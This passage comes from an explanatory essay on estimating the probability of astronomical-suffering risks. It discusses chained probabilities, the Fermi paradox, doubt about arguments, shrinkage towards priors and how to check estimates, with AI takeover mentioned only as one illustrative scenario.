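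Here too, the odds depend on whether the settlements' outcomes are independent. If a single ruler or AI system decides how all ten settlements treat their minds, they succeed or fail together. The chance that all ten turn out well rises from 11% to 80%, but the chance that all ten go badly rises from one in ten million to 20%. Concentrated power therefore makes a mixed future less likely and both extremes more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would probably work out what is good, come to want it and mostly achieve it. They disagree, because a ruler could learn what is right without wanting to do it.

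## How should doubt about the steps and the argument change the estimate?

Nearly every number in this debate is a guess. Someone who gives a step a probability of 0.5 may think of it as a coin toss, or may have no idea whether it is almost certain or almost impossible. They may also doubt that the steps describe the problem correctly. Both kinds of doubt can sometimes raise the estimate, even though they sound like reasons to lower it.

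### What a product of best guesses hides

The Fermi paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem almost inevitable, yet we see no sign of any. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for a series of factors, such as the share of stars with planets and the share of those planets where life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this method creates the paradox, because it treats each factor as if it were known exactly.

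Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with nine invented factors, which multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around any one star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1 and the product is one in a billion. With these best guesses, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance of having none is about 4 × 10^-44. But when they let each factor vary across its range, the simulated galaxy had no intelligent life 21% of the time. The average is still 100 stars with intelligent life, because a few simulated galaxies have far more than 100.

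"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges based on current science and gets a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, with a median of 0.32. It puts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 38%, before accounting for the fact that we haven't seen anyone else. Most of the uncertainty is about how easily life begins, so it also affects the claim that animals are already suffering on other planets. Multiplying billions of habitable planets by a best guess of how often life begins could suggest a vast amount of such suffering when there may well be none.

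Sandberg and colleagues think the lack of any sign of alien civilisations is only very weak evidence that civilisations die out early or never leave home. A surprising observation should mostly change the estimate we were least sure of, in this case how likely life is to begin. Some people treat the lack of signs as stronger evidence, which would make two steps towards astronomical suffering, surviving and spreading into space, less likely.

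### Which figure matters for a decision

Suppose that an outcome needs three independent steps. Each has a chance of either 0.9 or 0.01, and we think the two are equally likely. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Number of steps with a chance of 0.9 | Combinations | Chance that all three steps happen |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 0.81% |
| One | 3 | 0.009% |
| None | 1 | 0.0001% |

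The average is about 9.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the first row. Yet half of the combinations give a chance of less than one in 10,000.

Someone who has to act now should use the 9.4% estimate. If a country faced a thousand unrelated dangers like this one, about 94 of them would happen, and a government that had planned only for the typical case would be badly unprepared. The spread matters more if there is time for research before acting. Finding out the true chance of one step would move the estimate to either 18.6% or 0.2%, so research could be very valuable.

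An entry in an essay contest applied this method to AI. Its writer asked 42 people about a version of Carlsmith's premises, then combined randomly chosen answers to each premise 5,000 times. The headline estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 1.6%, and about half of the combinations gave less than 3%. Critics objected that this estimate was a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low values much more influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average was 9.7%. The 7.6% of combinations with a risk above 35% contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to that average, which is more than the entire headline estimate.

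The critics are right about which figure to use for a decision. In the three-step example, the geometric mean of the odds would give about 0.1% for something that happens 9.4% of the time. One defender replied that this kind of average has the best record for combining forecasts of complex events. That may be true, but combining several people's opinions about one question is different from averaging over the possible answers to it. Drawing each premise's probability from a different respondent also removes any correlation between the steps.

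Digital sentience is either possible or not, and the 0.5 for its possibility in the five-step chain for astronomical suffering reflects that nobody knows which. The chain's 1.25% is therefore an average of 2.5% if digital sentience is possible and zero if it isn't. Until somebody settles the question, 1.25% is the right figure to act on for anyone who accepts the other steps.

### Doubt about the argument itself

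A calculation gives the probability of an outcome only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which X is the outcome and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a long chain of steps gives astronomical suffering a probability of one in a million. Suppose too that there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the probability would then be 1%. The estimate becomes:

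0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

That is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

A 5% chance of a flaw is not too high an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A calculation can also rest on a wrong theory even if its arithmetic is correct. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. A calculation about digital minds could fail in the same way if it assumed the wrong theory of consciousness.

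Long arguments for safety are especially vulnerable to mistakes. One paper took about 30 steps to show that a particle collider had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Ord and colleagues point out that a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, more than a million times the risk the paper had calculated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, because the chance that such a figure is wrong is far greater than the figure itself.

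A critic who multiplies the probabilities of many steps to show that s-risks are negligible is also relying on a long argument. Each extra step lowers the calculated probability but adds another chance of error. Past some point, adding steps hardly lowers the probability that a reasonable person should assign.

The formula can also narrow disagreements. One critic of Toby Ord multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a two in a million chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction within a century. Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe of this kind was one in 30, more than 10,000 times as high. If the critic allowed a 5% chance that the five stages were badly chosen and Ord's figure was right instead, the critic's estimate would rise to about one in 600, a twentieth of Ord's.

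### What the correction does and does not license

The formula shows that a chain alone can't justify a figure like one in a million unless the chance of a flaw is tiny or the outcome would be extremely unlikely even if the argument were flawed. It doesn't show that one in 2,000 is correct, because the 1% probability given a flaw in that example is also a guess. The answer would be about one in 200 if that probability were 10%, and about one in 170,000 if it were one in 10,000. The result depends almost entirely on how likely someone would think astronomical suffering was if they had never seen the argument.

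Finding a flaw doesn't prove that the danger is real, either. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be here to ask if it hadn't. They corrected the argument and found that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held.

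Doubt about an argument matters most when the argument gives an extreme probability, such as one in a billion or 99.9%, because almost any alternative estimate would be less extreme. The five-step chain's 1.25% is much less extreme than either. If there were a 20% chance that the chain is flawed, the estimate would become 1% plus a fifth of the probability that applies if it is flawed. The total would be 2% if that probability is 5%, and still about 1% if it is nearly zero.

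This reasoning need not make every wild claim worth taking seriously. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Astronomical suffering is different because people have described ways it could happen. But the possible benefits and harms of a measure to prevent it could also cancel out, if nobody can tell which is more likely.

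### Shrinking towards a prior

*Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends an adjustment that seems to go the other way. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not as good as one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A sensible diner starts by assuming the restaurant is about as good as a typical one, an assumption called a prior, and adjusts only as far as the reviews justify. Karnofsky argues that donors should treat rough estimates of a charity's impact the same way.

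He also gives a mathematical version. Measure the value of actions in units chosen so that a typical action is worth 0 and the usual spread (the standard deviation) is 1. Someone then claims that a particular action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its typical error is also X. If both the prior and the error follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is:

X ÷ (X² + 1)

A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so more extravagant claims get less weight. This blocks the argument that even a 0.01% chance of an enormous benefit must outweigh everything else.

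This result is a good reply to anyone who calls s-risks a priority simply because their scale is large. But it depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 1, a claim of 10 would shrink only to 5. A bell curve also makes vast outcomes practically impossible from the start, which defenders of work on s-risks would dispute.

Karnofsky describes much the same process as Ord and colleagues. Both move a weakly supported estimate towards the prior, which is what one would otherwise believe. Doubt therefore raises an estimate of one in a million from a chain of assumptions, which is probably below the prior, but lowers a claim of enormous expected benefit, which is far above it. A critic and an advocate can both appeal to uncertainty, and their real disagreement is about the prior.

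Nobody knows how to choose a starting estimate for astronomical suffering. A website that ranks beers can start from the average rating of all its beers. GiveWell admits that even a deworming charity has no obvious equivalent, because it could be compared with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. We have no cases of civilisations settling space from which to take an average.

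GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* adds that an estimate based on weaker evidence should carry less weight even after this kind of adjustment. That may be sensible advice about how boldly to act, but it isn't a reason to think the outcome less likely, because the adjusted probability should already reflect how weak the evidence is.

### Risks that resist analysis

In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel explains why people tend to worry most about the dangers they understand least. Suppose several dangers each seem at first to have a 10% chance of being a major threat. If people could study them all properly, about nine in ten would turn out not to be major threats. Scientists can study climate change with tested models and historical data, so the worry that it will end humanity tends to fade. They can't do the same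 for misaligned AI, so the estimate for that danger stays near 10%.

Garfinkel thinks the pattern need not be a bias, though it may look like one. He compares it to choosing between two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays out. The player then learns from the manufacturer that the first machine never pays, but the second has no markings and nobody can identify it. The player should choose the second machine, even though it is probably worthless too.

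The three-step example has the same feature. In seven of the eight combinations, learning the true chances would lower the estimate from 9.4% to less than 1%. A person who gives 9.4% today should therefore expect that estimate to look too high later, even though it is correct given what they know now.

However, the 10% starting estimate has to be reasonable. One reader thought that about 99% of the dangers that provoke an "oh, maybe" later turn out not to be plausible threats. Even if those had a 1% chance of causing disaster and the rest were certain to cause it, the starting estimate should be only about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the few most plausible dangers, and that something like the collapse of honeybee populations should start below 1%. It isn't obvious which group s-risks belong to. They are at least as hard to study as misaligned AI, so if some people still worry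 about them after years of discussion, that is not much evidence that the worry is justified.

David Thorstad draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same pattern, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert suggested to him that if we worry about extinction at all, we should worry about the dangers that nobody can rule out. Thorstad agreed with this conditional claim, but he thinks that when asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war all turn out to be less likely to kill everyone than people feared, estimates for the remaining dangers should fall too.

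Gibert compared the problem to that of an author who believes every sentence in a book but also believes that the book must contain a mistake somewhere. If we know that one of 50 sentences is false and the first 49 are true, the last one must be false. But if we don't already know that one is false, finding 49 true sentences is a reason to trust the fiftieth. Thorstad replied that, similarly, ruling out familiar existential risks makes obscure ones more likely only if we have separate evidence that the total risk is high.

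This seems right, but how far the estimate should fall depends on what the failed warnings have in common with the new one. Suppose the process that produces warnings of disaster is equally likely to be fairly reliable, with 20% of its warnings correct, or poor, with 1% correct. The next warning then has a 10.5% chance of being correct. After five false alarms, that chance falls to about 5.9%, so in this example they are a reason to cut the estimate by nearly half, but not by a factor of a hundred. A false alarm about an asteroid is also evidence only about how well people judge such dangers, not about how a civilisation would treat digital minds.

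Thorstad also warned about averaging forecasts. If the true probability is tiny, a forecaster who thinks it isn't tiny will dominate the average. For example, if nine people say one in a million and the tenth says 10%, the average is 1%. The 9.4% in the three-step example has the same problem. An average over possibilities is the right figure for a decision only if the high possibilities deserve the weight they get. If someone gives half the weight to a chance of 0.9 merely because they can't rule it out, the answer mostly reflects that choice.

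He suggests using a range of probabilities when uncertainty is very wide, or planning for several scenarios without assigning numbers. For the five-step chain, modest changes to each step gave estimates from 0.08% to 9.6%, and reporting that range is more honest than giving a single figure. But a range alone doesn't settle what a donor should do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers opposed without data from large statistical trials. It argues that people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is just one of the options. The same applies to s-risks, although a donor with good alternatives can reasonably ask for firmer evidence.

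### Vague terms and one-sided debates

Long arguments can also go wrong because their terms are vague. A forecaster who was uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk gave the example of a tax on the value of land. The supply of land is fixed, so in theory taxing it doesn't discourage production. This reasoning has persuaded many people, but somebody has to measure what the land would be worth without its buildings, and the measurement may bring back the inefficiency the tax was supposed to avoid. The forecaster worried that arguments about superintelligent AI, which often describe an ideal and unlimited agent, would similarly fail when applied to actual machines.

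The chain for astronomical suffering has several terms of this kind. For example, Caviola and Saad's experts were judging minds with a roughly human capacity for welfare, but the low-compute programs that a civilisation copies most may be much simpler. If there are four places where a term might change its meaning, and each has a 90% chance of being harmless, the argument has about a 66% chance of being valid. Some of the remaining 34% could still involve astronomical suffering, since a different understanding of suffering might include beings that the chain leaves out.

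The same forecaster suspected that people hear better arguments for AI risk than against it because of who bothers to write. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else, while those who find it convincing may spend years improving the case. Something similar has probably happened with s-risks, where even the conjunctive critique appears mostly in the writings of people who reject it. Readers should therefore not be too impressed that advocates have an answer to every objection. But the imbalance is also a weak reason to think the advocates are wrong, because a small group of specialists would write most of the literature on a real danger too.

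### Unforeseen futures and quiet records

No list of possible futures is complete. Suppose that the futures people have thought of have a total probability of 80%, and that 1.25% of them contain astronomical suffering. If u is the share of unforeseen futures that contain it, the overall probability is:

0.8 × 1.25% + 0.2 × u

The total rises only if unforeseen futures are worse than the ones already listed. Baumann's comparison with medieval knights, who couldn't have imagined the atomic bomb, suggests that some will be. But the knights couldn't have imagined anaesthetics either, so unforeseen developments can also reduce suffering. The lists of routes to astronomical suffering came from a search for things that could go wrong, so the futures they leave out may be better on average than the ones they include.

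Good surprises don't always cancel bad ones, though. On the broad definition, one part of a civilisation can be happier than expected while another part contains enough suffering for an s-risk. An unforeseen development lowers the risk only if it prevents or relieves that suffering. A cheap way of building minds that can't feel pain might do this.

If harm follows a power law, as Gloor suggested, the absence of extreme harm in the past is only weak evidence that future harm will be small. Magnus Vinding, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, has made the same point. Suppose that 99 centuries out of 100 bring one unit of harm and the other brings 10,000. The long-run average is about 101 units per century. Someone who looks back over 20 centuries has an 82% chance of seeing none of the bad ones, in which case they would conclude that the average is 1.

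This shows only that the danger could be much greater than the record suggests. A disaster that has never happened might be rare or impossible, and we can't tell which from the record alone. The record is even less informative about most s-risks, because no earlier century could have produced one. Nobody in the Roman Empire could have mistreated a digital mind, so those centuries shouldn't count as evidence that the risk is low.

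### Checking a chained argument

A chain should include only steps that the outcome requires. The five-step chain includes two steps that some s-risks don't need, digital sentience and a permanent failure to correct the problem. If a critic keeps both, the product of the probabilities is an estimate for one kind of s-risk, not s-risks in general.

Forecasters should also estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have happened. This is easier if the question describes a world where they have. For example, "Will people correct the problem?" becomes "Will a civilisation that let vast numbers of digital minds suffer correct the problem?"

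Another check is to divide the problem up differently and see whether the answer is similar. Instead of following events in order, one could ask who ends up in control. These numbers are again invented:

| Who controls the future | Probability | Chance of astronomical suffering | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that nobody controls | 0.2 | 3.6% | 0.72% |
| A small group of people | 0.2 | 5% | 1% |
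| Many groups, or nobody | 0.6 | 1% | 0.6% |

The total is about 2.3%, nearly twice the chain's 1.25%, which is fairly good agreement for such rough inputs. If the two had differed by a factor of a hundred, at least one breakdown would have left something out. Agreement is much better evidence if different people supply the numbers without seeing one another's, because one person will tend to adjust the second set until it matches the first. Ord and colleagues recommend having independent groups repeat a calculation, and having one team try to establish the danger while another tries to assess it neutrally. They also suggest testing a method on smaller and more common disasters. For s-risks, that could mean doing the missing count of how often new technology has increased suffering.

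Finally, it is worth breaking down the opposite outcome too. Once a civilisation has created vast numbers of digital minds, the five-step chain gives a 0.2 chance that they suffer severely and a 0.5 chance that nobody corrects it, or 10% for both. Now suppose someone lists what it would take to avoid this. People must know which programs can suffer (0.7), care enough to protect them (0.8), be able to enforce that protection everywhere (0.7), and keep it up (0.8). The product is:

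0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.31

The probabilities of suffering and no suffering should add up to 100%, but 10% and 31% add up to only 41%. The missing 59% belongs to futures that at least one of the lists wrongly leaves out, such as those in which nobody cares about digital minds but these minds don't suffer because painless designs are the cheapest.
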